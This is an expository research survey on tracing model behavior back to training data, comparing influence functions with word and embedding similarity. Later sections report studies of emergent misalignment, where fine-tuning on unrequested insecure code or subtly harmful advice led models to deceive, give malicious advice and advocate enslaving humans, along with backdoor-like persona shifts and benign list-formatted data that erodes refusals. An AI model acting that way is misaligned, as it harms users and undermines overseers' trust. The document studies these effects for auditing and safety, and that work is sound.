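Misra and Mahowald used retraining to test whether models need exact examples of a grammatical construction to learn it. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) describes how they removed phrases such as "a beautiful five days" from a training corpus. Models trained on the rest still learned the construction, apparently from related ones. An auditor who looked only for exact instances would have found data that could teach the construction but that the model did not need.

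Finally, the effect may come from a few tokens in a document that is mostly about something else. A document's gradient is a sum over its tokens, so its influence is too. For a query about the first president of the United States, Grosse and colleagues often found the influence concentrated where the training text goes on to name "George". Both an embedding and an averaged influence score can miss such a passage because they describe the whole document. If five tokens on a page of 1,000 score 1 and the rest score 0, the page averages 0.005 and ranks below a useless page where every token scores 0.01.

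Grosse and colleagues noticed that when a handful of tokens carried nearly all of a sequence's influence, the sequence often looked irrelevant to the query. They marked such sequences as spurious and generally left them out of their examples, but said they did not know whether the high influence scores were errors or genuine. If some were genuine, the published examples make influential text look more relevant than it is.

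### Is influence just another kind of similarity?

One could object that influence only replaces one similarity with another, since its formula compares two vectors. Without the Hessian, and with every gradient scaled to length 1, the formula is a cosine. Sindlinger and colleagues test this score and two others that first transform the gradients to account for curvature. *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* (2021) defines the similarity of two inputs by how well a network can distinguish them. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) write a version of influence with an explicit kernel, a matrix that measures how much a weight change prompted by one input would carry over to another.

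The objection is right about the mathematics. But premise 2 of the auditor's inference, that the data behind a behavior share its subject, needs a similarity that someone can judge by reading the texts, and gradient similarity also depends on the model. For each of four models, Grosse and colleagues found the ten English sequences with the most influence on an English query, then measured the influence of those sequences on Korean and Turkish translations of the query. The sequences had almost no influence on the translations in the smallest model, and their influence grew with model size. The translations had the same meaning as the original query, so the effect of shared meaning on influence depended on the model.

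Influence also depends on the state of training, since a page that produces a large gradient early on may produce almost none once the model predicts it well. The choice of loss matters too. In one of Yu and colleagues' tests, a document that taught the model an invented fact ranked 582nd out of 1,000 with the usual loss and first with log-odds, with the same model and texts. The choice of layer also matters. In a small text classifier, *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022) reports an average gradient cosine between different examples of 0.035 in the first layer and 0.23 in the last.

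Even with these dependencies, an influence score may be no deeper than a search by subject. Kowal and colleagues argue that using a single reply as the query favors training text with the same wording. This is plausible because the query gradient covers every token of the reply, including those unrelated to the behavior of interest. Someone who wants to know why a model flatters its users may get back documents that share a few phrases with one flattering answer. Influence scores can explain only the behavior used as the query, and an auditor is often not concerned with a reply's exact wording.

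Gradient similarity and semantic similarity are not interchangeable, because they usually rank training data differently. Schoenegger and Roth compared 12 scoring methods on seven fine-tuned models and found low agreement between gradient methods and those based on embeddings, hidden states or shared words. Agreement varied considerably across tasks but was stable across models, which suggests that it depends more on the kind of behavior than on the model.

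## How often similarity and influence agree, and the special case of facts

Few auditors will read more than the first hundred documents in a ranking of training data, so they mainly need to know whether similarity and influence put the same documents at the top. Anders and colleagues measured this for word overlap and estimated influence.

### The top hundred

They had the language model Gemini write 100 short prompts, such as "Renewable energy sources include" and "When the phone rang, she quickly", and let six small models complete them. Each prompt together with its completion made up one query. For every query, they ranked the same 100,000 web documents twice, once by BM25 and once by the size of an influence estimate. The estimate used EK-FAC, a refinement of the K-FAC approximation to the Hessian. They could not afford more documents, because a single query on OLMo 2 1B, a model with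 about a billion weights, took about an hour on 16 graphics processors. The averages for that model were:

| How far down the other list | BM25's top 100 found in the influence list | Influence's top 100 found in the BM25 list | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 11% | 11% | 0.1% |
| First 1,000 | 34% | 28% | 1% |
| First 20,000 | about 80% | about 65% | 20% |

Anders and colleagues call this significant agreement, and it is significant compared with chance. Two unrelated rankings would share an average of 0.1 documents per query in their top hundreds, and these two share 11. But the other 89 of the hundred most influential documents are missing from BM25's top hundred. An auditor who read BM25's top thousand results would find 28 of the hundred, and one who read the top 20,000 would still miss about 35.

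The two middle columns also differ from each other. A document that shares many words with the query is more likely to be influential than an influential document is to share many words with the query. We would expect this if shared wording were only one of several ways a document can be influential. The gap appeared near the top of the lists in all six models. The paper's significance tests cover this gap, not the 11%.

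Agreement ranged from almost complete to none, depending on the query. The top three documents on the two lists matched closely for "Renewable energy sources include" but had nothing in common for "If you look closely, you will notice". This might be because only the first prompt fixes a subject, but Anders and colleagues did not sort their prompts by kind and so could not test this. For a prompt about opening a locked door, a page on Scrum, a method of managing software projects, ranked third by BM25 and 9,772nd by influence.

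The 11% is a rough figure for several reasons. BM25 compares words, not meanings, and Anders and colleagues expect embeddings to do better. The influence estimates also contain errors. When the researchers replaced EK-FAC with plain gradient matches, the overlap fell from 11% to 1%. Since EK-FAC is the better estimate and agreed more with BM25, some of the remaining disagreement probably comes from errors in the estimates. The 100,000 random documents are also a tiny part of a corpus of billions. They probably don't include the few pages that taught a model some particular thing, in which case both lists rank documents that mattered little. The developers of Qwen, Llama and Gemma do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot tell whether those models were trained on these documents at all.

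### Meaning instead of words

Embedding models do more than count words, which is all BM25 does, yet Schoenegger and Roth found a negligible rank correlation between them and gradient methods of estimating influence, averaged over tasks and models. They compared 12 methods, including two recent embedding models with eight billion weights each. They fine-tuned seven language models on each of five data sets, which covered general instructions, math problems, programming problems, reading comprehension and fact tracing. They took 1,000 random examples from each data set and had each method score how much the examples mattered to one another.

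A second, less demanding test checked whether one method's scores could predict which of two training examples another method would rank higher for a given query. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Embeddings and word overlap predicted each other with more than 65% accuracy in some pairings, but no pairing of a gradient method with an embedding model reached that level. The test is also lenient because it fits a separate weight for each query, and the weight can be negative, so a method that ranked everything backwards would count as a perfect predictor.

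Agreement between families of methods was about equally low on all five tasks in the pairwise test, although Schoenegger and Roth describe it as dependent on the task. The task made a clearer difference to what examples had in common when several methods placed them close together. In the math and programming data, these examples tended to share a structure, such as the way a solution breaks the problem into steps, while in the reading comprehension and fact-tracing data they tended to share a type of question.

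Agreement varied widely between examples, even within one data set. For one programming example, the five nearest neighbors by gradient and the five nearest by embedding had four in common, and all of them set the same coding task. For another, four of the five nearest by embedding were about the example's problem, but the five nearest by gradient had no visible connection to it.

These results do not prove that similarity in meaning is a poor guide to causes, because the gradient methods also produced different rankings. Rankings from plain gradients and from gradients adjusted for curvature were nearly uncorrelated, although each predicted the other well in the pairwise test. A similarity score cannot closely match both estimates of influence when they differ this much. A better test requires changing the training and measuring the effect on the model.

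### Relevant examples and effective ones

Li, Le and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on Olmo 3 7B in *LoRIF*. They gave the model 1,000 questions and used three methods to search its 2.2 million fine-tuning examples for the sources of each answer. RepSim compares the final layer's hidden states at the last token. LoGRA and LoRIF are influence functions that work on compressed gradients, and LoRIF's compression can keep more detail in the same space.

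A language model then graded the top example from each method for relevance, from 1 (completely irrelevant) to 5 (a nearly identical problem or task). To measure the examples' effect, the researchers trained the finished model for one more step on the top eight and recorded how much more probable its original answer became.

| Method | Relevance of the top example (1 to 5) | Effect of one further training step (%) |
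|---|---|---|
| RepSim (hidden states) | 2.83 | 0.144 |
| LoGRA (gradients) | 2.49 | 0.546 |
| LoRIF (gradients) | 3.04 | 0.986 |

RepSim returned more relevant examples than LoGRA, but training on them had only about a quarter as much effect. An auditor who judged the two methods by reading their results would have chosen the wrong one. LoRIF did best on both measures, however, so a single method can do well on relevance and effect. As in the comparison of EK-FAC with plain gradients, the better influence estimate retrieved text that looked more like the query. But the grader rated 17.8% of LoRIF's top examples completely irrelevant. Some of these may be errors and others real influences that a reader would not recognize, and the grades don't show which are which.

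The effect measure favors gradient methods because a gradient match predicts how much a small training step on one text will help with another, which is very close to what the test measures. The test also uses the finished model, so it does not show what an example contributed to the original training run.

Li and colleagues also retrained a smaller model, GPT-2 small, where neither problem arises. They trained five models on each of 100 random halves of its training data. For each query, they added up the scores of the documents in a half and checked whether the sum predicted how well the models trained on that half would do on that query. The rank correlation between prediction and result was 0.34 with LoRIF's scores and 0.01 with RepSim's.

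This is strong evidence against RepSim as a general measure of influence, but weaker evidence against similarity search. The state at the last token is a crude summary of a text, and a good embedding model might do better. The test also adds up scores over half the corpus, while a search only needs the top few documents to be right.

A search by subject could miss training examples like one in the Olmo 3 fine-tuning data. Li and colleagues looked for examples that both gradient methods ranked first for many queries but that RepSim did not retrieve. In one of them, a user asks for a hateful monologue against a minority and presents it as a record of a fictional future. The response raises safety concerns, adds a disclaimer and then writes the monologue. This example ranked first for queries as different as a text on the psychological effects of verbal abuse and a legal case about consumer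 protection.

Li and colleagues suggest that the model had learned a general habit of adding a disclaimer and then complying. They picked the example because it fitted the pattern they were looking for, and they did not retrain the model without it, so this remains a hypothesis. If it is right, an auditor going by the subject of the query would have had no reason to look at this example.

### What influence rankings bring up

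Two earlier studies introduced the idea that influential text can share a method or manner with the output rather than a subject. Grosse and colleagues concluded in 2023 that influence becomes more abstract as models grow. In their smallest model, the most influential sequences tended to share words with the query, as the lawsuit about elevator clips did with the question about hair clips. In their model with 52 billion weights, the most influential sequences more often shared an idea or a form of reasoning with the query.

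The replies they studied came from an AI assistant larger than any of the four models they analyzed. Because influence patterns changed so much with model size, the researchers were unsure how far their conclusions applied to the assistant. They also analyzed only pretraining, so their results concern how a reply became one that a model might write. Fine-tuning may have determined why the assistant chose that reply.

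*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis et al., 2024) compared factual questions with reasoning questions. The most influential documents often contained the answer to a factual question, but usually not the answer to a reasoning question. For reasoning questions, they tended to demonstrate a procedure, for example with a formula or code.

Part of the evidence came from comparing rankings across questions. Suppose two questions ask for the slope of a line but use different numbers. A document is unlikely to contain both answers, but one that explains how to compute a slope would help with either. Ruis and colleagues found that influence scores for questions of the same type were positively correlated, as one would expect if the model relied on such explanations.

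After adjusting for how much information each reply contained, the researchers found that individual documents influenced answers to factual questions more than answers to reasoning questions, and that this influence varied more from document to document. The pattern was especially clear in the larger of their two models, which had 35 billion weights. They take this as a sign that factual answers depend on specific, infrequent documents, so whether a sample of the corpus contains the right ones is partly a matter of luck. The 11% overlap comes from a random sample, which is another reason to treat it with caution.

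Both studies rely on influence estimates for models too large to retrain for each question, and both predate current models. Some newer results fit their findings, such as the structure shared by neighboring math examples in Schoenegger and Roth's data, which is close to what Ruis and colleagues mean by a procedure. The 2026 work on Olmo 3's social reasoning fits less well, because the most influential data for factual social science questions resembled technical documentation and expository prose. But that work compared whole categories of documents, so it could easily have missed a few pages that stated the answers. To test whether facts come from the pages that state them, researchers need to know which pages those are.

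### Supporting documents

A supporting document is a training document that states or entails a fact the model gives. Fact tracing is the task of finding the supporting documents for a given fact.

Premise 2 of the auditor's inference, the assumption that the data behind a behavior share its subject, is most likely to hold for facts. A model cannot work out a stranger's birthplace from general principles. Unless it guessed, the information must have been somewhere in its training data, usually in text that names both the person and the place. So for an arbitrary fact, the supporting documents as a group are very likely to be the cause of the model's answer.

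A document that supports a fact did not necessarily cause the model to state it. Anyone can check for support by reading the document's text, without looking at the model. The document's influence also depends on the rest of the training data, and may be almost zero if many other pages state the same fact. A method can therefore do well at fact tracing without measuring influence.

In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) introduced the task and used it to compare BM25 with two families of attribution methods, one based on gradients and one on the model's internal vectors. They carefully tuned the attribution methods by trying different layers and saved versions of the model, and they improved one of the methods. BM25 still beat them all on FTRACE-TREX, a benchmark of real facts. The attribution methods were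 much more competitive on a second benchmark, which used synthetic facts, especially when the training text expressed a fact in varied words.

In an example from *FASTTRACK* (2024), BM25 returned three passages for a query about the size of a media company's audience. One was correct, one contradicted the query and one was unrelated. All three shared words with the query, and BM25 does not distinguish a statement from its contradiction. When the researchers paraphrased the queries in FTRACE-TREX, BM25's precision and recall both fell sharply, so its earlier success depended partly on queries that repeated the wording of the training text.

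The gradient method TracIn, which adds up how closely gradients match across saved versions of a model, had a different weakness in the same study. It missed supporting examples whose question and answer were structured differently from the query's. This is probably because each training example hides a word for the model to fill in, and hiding the same word produces similar gradients whatever the sentence states.

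*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) measured support and influence separately. It compared BM25 and an embedding model called Gecko with its own gradient method, TrackStar. BM25 was better at finding text that stated the fact. But training the model for one more step on a document retrieved by TrackStar raised the probability of the correct answer more than training on one retrieved by the other methods.

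TrackStar's documents even had more effect than sentences from T-REx, a data set that links facts to sentences expressing them. A document can make an answer more likely without stating the fact. For example, a page that mentions Warsaw many times might make "Warsaw" a more likely answer to any question about a birthplace. Such a page could contribute to a wrong answer as easily as to a correct one.

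The same study also compared facts that the model got right with facts that it got wrong. All the methods retrieved supporting documents about equally well for both, and slightly better for the facts the model got wrong. So a search can find a supporting document in the training data even when the model never learned the fact well enough to state it. Finding such a document shows that the model had an opportunity to learn the fact, but finding out whether the document made the difference would require retraining.

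### A benchmark with a known source

BM25 beats gradient methods on some fact-tracing benchmarks and loses to them on others. The reason is hard to find because the benchmarks differ in so many ways at once. Yu and colleagues therefore built CATT, a benchmark in which they could vary one property at a time.

They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a model with four billion weights, on made-up facts. In one task, each fact is that an invented function always returns the same invented value. In the other, each fact is a rule for sorting objects into queues, such as sending every stalled vehicle to the same queue. No other text contains these facts, so the documents that teach a fact are its only possible source. The queries use a format that never appears in those documents. For a fact with $N$ supporting documents, a method's score is the share of those documents that it ranks in its top $N$.

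BM25 did well throughout, because an invented function's name appears in the query and the supporting documents but almost nowhere else. Hidden-state similarity was weak throughout. The gradient methods did worse as the number of documents per fact grew. Between 1 and 50 documents, the score for TRAK, which compares randomly compressed gradients, fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1. EK-FAC fell from 0.70 to 0.45 on the same task. The other gradient methods never scored above 0.35, and no gradient method scored above 0.32 on the sorting rules.

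Yu and colleagues then added distractors, which are documents with exactly the same format as the queries but about other functions. The distractors reduced TRAK's score to nearly zero and also lowered EK-FAC's. The benchmark counts every distractor in the top $N$ as an error, which is right if the aim is to find where the fact came from. But a distractor may have taught the model how to answer a query in that format, just as another man's biography may have taught Olmo 3 how to write Willison's, so a high influence score for a distractor is not always a mistake.

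### Token dilution and its repair

Most of the gradient methods' failures on CATT have a more ordinary explanation. The methods average over whole documents, which can hide a few important tokens, a problem Yu and colleagues call dilution. In the earlier example, a page with five important tokens among a thousand ranked below a useless page. If only the ten highest-scoring tokens on each page count, the first page scores 0.5 and the useless one still scores 0.01.

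The usual loss makes the problem worse because its factor of $1-p$ shrinks the gradient of any token the model already predicts well, which after training often includes the tokens that state the fact. More documents per fact probably strengthen the effect, because the model becomes more certain of a fact it sees more often.

In the sorting task, for example, one document ranked 1,499th out of 1,500 under the usual loss. Its highest-scoring tokens were the names of the objects, which do not decide the answer. With log-odds, the loss that removes the factor $1-p$, the highest scores moved to the words that give the outcome, and the document rose to 12th.

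Yu and colleagues combined the two repairs, log-odds gradients and an average over only the top ten tokens. The scores below are for the plain gradient match, without any Hessian, on invented functions with distractors and 50 documents per fact:

| Tokens that count | Usual loss | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| Top ten | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Each repair helped somewhat, and together they made the ranking perfect. The gradients already contained the information, but the averaging and the choice of loss had hidden it. Across six gradient methods, the combined repairs raised the average score by 35 to 72 percentage points. An auditor who had tried only the standard versions might have concluded that gradients contain no information about where a fact comes from.

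Recovering supporting documents tests only retrieval, so Yu and colleagues also removed the top-ranked documents from FTRACE-TREX and retrained the model. When they removed the most documents, removing those chosen by standard TRAK reduced the model's factual accuracy by 8%, and removing those chosen with log-odds reduced it by 40%. With both repairs, the reduction for EK-FAC rose from 30% to 46%, the largest of all. Most of the gain came from log-odds. Counting only the top tokens changed the result by at most six percentage points in either direction, perhaps because the evidence in real documents is less concentrated.

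The best number of tokens also differed between the two tasks in CATT. Yu and colleagues could compare different numbers because they knew the right documents, which an auditor of a real model does not know. All of their queries have single-token answers, so it is unclear how well the repairs work for long replies.

### When matching words is enough

BM25 did well on facts in ordinary prose as well as on CATT, where invented names could explain its success. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) trained two small models from scratch, one on Wikipedia abstracts and one on old books from Project Gutenberg. The first model wrote short factual statements about a subject, and the second continued passages from novels and other books. For each text, they looked for the most influential training passages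 and trained the model for one more step on them. They then measured how much the probability of the text changed, in either direction.

They tested BM25, Gecko, a simplified TrackStar and their own method, DABGO. DABGO trains one copy of the finished model slightly toward the generated text and another slightly away from it, then picks the training passages whose loss differs most between the two copies.

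| Method | Facts, top passage | Facts, top 20 | Style, top passage | Style, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 159% | 68% | 76% | 104% |
| Gecko (embeddings) | 44% | 15% | 128% | 259% |
| TrackStar, simplified | 4% | 10% | 62% | 61% |
| DABGO | 134% | 77% | 98% | 471% |
| Random passages | 2% | 9% | 43% | 43% |

On facts, BM25's top choice had a larger effect than any other method's. Berdoz and colleagues attribute this to the strong overlap in wording between the model's statements and its training text. On style, BM25 did worse than both Gecko and DABGO. Style consists largely of sentence patterns and common words, which BM25 weights lightly.

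In Berdoz and colleagues' study, TrackStar hardly beat random passages on facts, although Chang and colleagues had found it more effective than BM25. The two studies used different models and kinds of query, and Berdoz and colleagues left out the part of TrackStar that adapts the Hessian to the query.

The table again shows the effects of a single further step, and the factual results come from only 25 texts. To check the rankings, the researchers took four texts generated by the Gutenberg model, removed between 20 and 100 top-ranked passages for each, and retrained from scratch. The loss rose most when they removed the passages DABGO ranked highest. This supports DABGO's ranking for style, but they did not repeat the check for facts, where BM25 had done best for the top passage and DABGO for the top 20.

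Word matching can therefore beat a poor influence estimate when the model's output repeats distinctive words from its source. Replies that state a fact usually do this, because they have to name the person, place or function the fact is about. Paraphrasing weakens the match, and a style or habit may leave no distinctive words to search for.

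## Data that changes behavior far from its own subject

Dispositions, unlike facts, can carry over from one subject to another. If a model learns to harm its users from training text about one topic, it can harm them on any other. Researchers found the best-known example by accident.

### Insecure code and its controls

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws the user had not asked for. Reddy and colleagues recount that these models then gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and expressed harmful preferences when asked questions unrelated to programming. One model advocated enslaving humans, according to *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026). Such broadly harmful behavior after fine-tuning on narrowly flawed data is called emergent misalignment.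 The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control data sets. One contained 6,000 closely matched programs without the flaws. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user wanted it for an educational purpose.

| Training data | Subject | Security flaws | User asked for them | Broadly harmful replies |
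|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Programming | Yes | No | Yes |
| Secure code | Programming | No | No | No |
| Educational insecure code | Programming | Yes | Yes | No |

All three data sets in the table are about programming, but their effects differ, so the subject cannot explain the difference. A filter for programming would keep or delete all three. A narrower filter for insecure code would also fail, because it would delete the educational control (the third set) along with the first. The control is harmless, since the flaws cause broad harm only when nobody requested them.

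Vetter and colleagues got the same effect without programming data, using medical, legal and security advice, each in a sound version and a subtly harmful one. The datasets' developers had already removed overtly harmful answers and any that safety classifiers flagged as dangerous. Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned four open-weight models on 5,400 examples at a time, then asked each resulting model eight open-ended questions, 30 times each. A language model graded the replies, and a reply counted as misaligned if it was both harmful and coherent.

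Models trained on the harmful advice gave misaligned replies between 16.67% and 35% of the time, depending on the model and the subject. Of the twelve models trained on the sound advice, nine gave no misaligned replies, and the highest rate was 0.42%.

### Old names for birds

Someone who read the insecure code closely might object to it. Betley and colleagues used training data without even that clue in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025). In one of their experiments, as described in *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), each training example asks for a species of bird, and the answer is one of 208 names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that are no longer in use. After fine-tuning on these answers, GPT-4.1 took on a consistent 19th-century persona that also appeared in replies about other subjects.

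No single example is concerning. "Swallow-tailed Hawk" is one of the obsolete names, while "Sharp-shinned Hawk", from the same book, is still current, and few auditors would notice the difference. Only the collection as a whole points to the 19th century, so a filter that scores examples one at a time has nothing to detect. A search for text about 19th-century life would not return a list of hawks either.

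The effect was much weaker in open-weight models, but Clarke and colleagues found that it also depends on the rest of the training data. They fine-tuned one such model, Qwen3-8B, on obsolete bird names, using prompts that all shared one incidental feature. The persona appeared in 8.1% of replies to new prompts with that feature. When they added current bird names to the training data, in prompts without the feature, the figure rose to 71.9%. The persona remained rare in replies to prompts that lacked the feature.

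By the definition of causal influence, the current names raised the rate of the 19th-century persona by 63.8 percentage points, although they are not archaic. Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model. When every training prompt uses an obsolete name, the data do not show whether old-fashioned answers go with obsolete names or with questions about birds, and the model tends to learn the link to birds. Adding the current names rules out that link, much as reviews of central but noisy hotels can change the prediction for quiet ones. An auditor who tested the obsolete names alone would have found little wrong with them.

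### Ordinary instructions that weaken refusals

Fine-tuning can also remove a disposition, such as a chat model's habit of refusing harmful requests. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) looked for the harmless examples that most weaken this habit. They started with Llama-2-7B-Chat, which gave no fully harmful replies in their tests, and two general instruction data sets, Alpaca and Dolly, from which they had filtered out malicious prompts.

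They ranked the examples by closeness to ten harmful answers in two ways. The first used the model's hidden states at the last token. The second used gradients over the first ten tokens of the reply and subtracted each example's closeness to refusals of the same ten requests. They fine-tuned the model on the top 100 examples and sent it 520 harmful requests. The table gives the share of replies that a grading model rated as fully harmful.

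| The 100 training examples | From Alpaca | From Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| Closest by hidden states | 71.0% | 31.8% |
| Closest by gradients | 66.5% | 53.3% |

For comparison, fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful examples gave 65.8%. The harmless examples from Alpaca therefore did about as much damage.

The highest figure comes from hidden states, so here a similarity measure did find data that caused the behavior. But the selected examples resembled the harmful answers in form, not in subject. The top Alpaca examples by hidden states were all lists or bullet points, and the gradient ranking favored lists and math. Hidden states were also unreliable. On GSM8K, a set of grade school math problems, the 100 closest examples led to fewer harmful replies (18.3%) than the 100 most distant (47.3%).

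Gradients gave more consistent results, but only with the subtraction. When He and colleagues ranked Alpaca by closeness to the harmful answers alone, the bottom 100 examples did slightly more damage than the top 100, at 53.1% against 46.6%. With the subtraction, the figure for the bottom 100 fell to 3.8%. The subtraction probably helps because it cancels what a harmful answer and a refusal of the same request have in common.

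He and colleagues then tested format directly by rewriting the answers in the 100 random Alpaca examples as lists, which raised the rate of harmful replies from 13.0% to 55.5%. The questions and the content of the answers stayed the same, so the list format must have caused most of the increase. The researchers conjecture that a refusal depends largely on the first few words of a reply, and that a model trained to begin with "1." is less likely to begin with "I'm sorry". An embedding search would be a poor way to find this cause, since Wettig and colleagues' embedding groups had little to do with format.

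Later work has found patterns similar to those seen with Llama-2. Reddy and colleagues ranked all 939,343 examples of a newer instruction data set, Tulu 3, by how well their gradients matched those of unsafe replies. The top fifth again included arithmetic word problems, along with plain coding tasks and failed attempts to use software tools. Models trained without that fifth were harder to attack.

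A commercial developer has had the same kind of problem. Anthropic found that part of Claude Opus 4.7's training contributed to dishonesty and left it out when building Opus 4.8, according to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*. That part covered business skills and robustness against adversarial agents. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) notes that the business data looked like ordinary training data with no relation to dishonesty.

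### Why a narrow lesson might spread

The leading explanation of emergent misalignment starts from pretraining, where a model learns to write in the voices of many characters, some of them malicious. A programmer who slips flaws into a stranger's code behaves like one of the malicious ones. Fine-tuning could fit the insecure code by teaching the model a narrow rule, such as "put flaws in code", or by strengthening the malicious character in general. According to Reddy and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues argue that fine-tuning favors the general solution because it is more stable, reaches a lower loss and has more influence on the text the model saw in pretraining.

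A linear model with two features shows how a general solution can win even when a narrow one would fit equally well. Suppose a "malicious character" feature has strength 3 on the training prompts and a "flawed code" feature has strength 1. Training has to find weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ with

$$3w_1+w_2=1$$

Many pairs satisfy this equation, including $w_1=0$ and $w_2=1$, which would confine the change to code. But gradient descent that starts from zero moves each weight in proportion to its feature's strength, so it ends at $w_1=0.3$ and $w_2=0.1$. The general feature then contributes 0.9 to the output and the narrow one 0.1. On a question about cooking, the "flawed code" feature is 0 but the "malicious character" feature is still 3, so the output is 0.9, compared with 1 on the training example.

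The strengths in this example are invented, and a real network is not linear. Still, the explanation fits the educational control well. A helpful assistant would give insecure code to a teacher who asks for it, so training on those examples should not strengthen a malicious character.

### Evidence for the persona explanation

If the explanation is right, researchers should be able to find such characters inside a model. They search with sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a hidden state into many features, some of which people can interpret. Researchers can then steer the model by adding a feature to its hidden states, or subtracting it, while the model writes.

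*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies a "toxic persona" feature that steers the original model toward misalignment more effectively than any other. In the pretraining data, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It also responded strongly to prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training by giving the assistant a different character.

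Vetter and colleagues looked for features that became more active after training on harmful advice than after training on sound advice. Both kinds of training share a subject, so the comparison cancels changes that come from the subject alone. Features for sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and attempts to bypass restrictions became more active, while features for refusal and the assistant's identity became less active.

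The researchers picked about 30 promising features in each model and steered with them. About a fifth could produce misaligned replies in a model trained only on sound advice. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with a single feature made 62% of replies misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on harmful advice. Features picked at random from those that had changed most had almost no effect.

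These results show that strengthening a persona is enough to cause broadly harmful behavior, but not that fine-tuning causes it this way. Subtracting features from fine-tuned models tests that more directly. Subtracting a single feature from the misaligned Gemma 2 models reduced their rate of harmful replies to about 1% on all three subjects. However, subtracting the features that were best at producing misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably remove it. The amount a feature changed during fine-tuning also did not predict how well it worked for steering. The successful features did not all correspond to the same character, since one produced megalomaniacal declarations and another produced rigid rules about how men and women should behave.

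### Evidence against it

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that the harm from fine-tuning is concentrated near the training data, whereas a model with a generally evil character should be evil everywhere. They took 822 user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how far each prompt's hidden state was from the average hidden state of the training prompts. Across 12 combinations of model and data set, prompts closer to the training data led to more harmful replies after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. In the original models, the correlation was only −0.07.

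Li and colleagues ran a similar comparison with models that they had only instructed to be evil. The correlation for these averaged −0.08 across four models, against −0.75 for the fine-tuned models, and the researchers conclude that emergent misalignment is not a general evil persona. But the instructed models varied widely. The correlation was +0.69 for Gemma and −0.66 for Olmo, almost the same as the −0.65 for the fine-tuned Olmo. So in one of the four models, an openly evil persona showed the pattern that supposedly distinguishes emergent misalignment from a persona.

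The other findings are harder to explain with a persona. Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. This cut the rate of misaligned replies by an average of 52.5%. They also compared the directions in which fine-tuning on different data sets shifted the hidden states. In Olmo, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, while those for bad medical advice and insecure code had one of −0.04. Removing the medical direction from the model trained on bad medical advice lowered its misalignment from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28%. If both data sets had strengthened the same persona, removing either direction should have lowered misalignment.

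The evidence best fits a weaker version of the explanation. Fine-tuning seems to strengthen one or more harmful characters. Which characters it strengthens depends on the data and their format, and they appear most readily on prompts that resemble the training prompts.

Closeness in hidden states therefore predicts where a harmful effect will show up, but not whether there will be one. Li and colleagues' main measure uses only the training prompts, so replacing the answers with sound ones would not change the distance to any question, even though fine-tuning on that data should not produce the effect. Adding a few random tokens to the end of a question left its meaning intact but could change the harmfulness of the replies by more than 50 points on a 100-point scale, and distance had almost no correlation with these changes.

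### How predictable the spread is

Developers might worry less about such spread if they could predict its extent. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models to give either unsafe or sycophantic advice on one subject, using many different training settings. They then compared the rate of the behavior on that subject with its rate on others. For each pair of subjects, the two rates followed the relation

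$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}})\approx\alpha+\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The transformation $\Phi^{-1}$ stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, which turns a curve into a straight line. With $\alpha=-0.5$ and $\beta=0.7$, for example, rates of 16%, 50% and 84% on the trained subject would go with rates of about 12%, 31% and 58% on the other.

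The lines accounted for at least 90% of the variation ($R^2 \geq 0.9$) for each of the 14 pairs of subjects. They were less accurate for models that had not been used to fit them, with a median $R^2$ of 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice. Some models also departed from the common pattern. For example, the slope from extreme sports to medical questions was 0.16 for OLMo-3-7B and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the others.

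Models that learned sycophancy on one subject, such as law, showed it at about the same rate on others, such as finance or sports. An auditor who noticed the flattery only in financial advice would have no reason to look at the legal training examples.

Common ways of restraining fine-tuning, such as penalizing large weights, barely changed the slope for unsafe advice. They reduced the spread mainly by weakening what the model learned. But training only the last three layers lowered the slope by a median of 0.28 in Qwen2.5-14B, so the spread depends on which layers are trained as well as on the data.

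These regularities help a developer who already knows which behavior to measure and has tested earlier models on the same pair of subjects. They would not have given anyone a reason to test a model trained on bird names for a 19th-century persona. Mukherjee and colleagues also studied transfer between kinds of advice, which are much more closely related than code and the enslavement of humanity. Li and colleagues' results on format suggest that a line fitted to advice may not hold for code.

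### Would a broader notion of meaning help?

One could reply that these cases are a problem only for a shallow notion of meaning. Unrequested insecure code and a reply in favor of enslaving humans are both malicious. If "meaning" includes the attitude a text expresses, the training data and the behavior are similar after all, and auditors have been comparing the wrong aspect of them.

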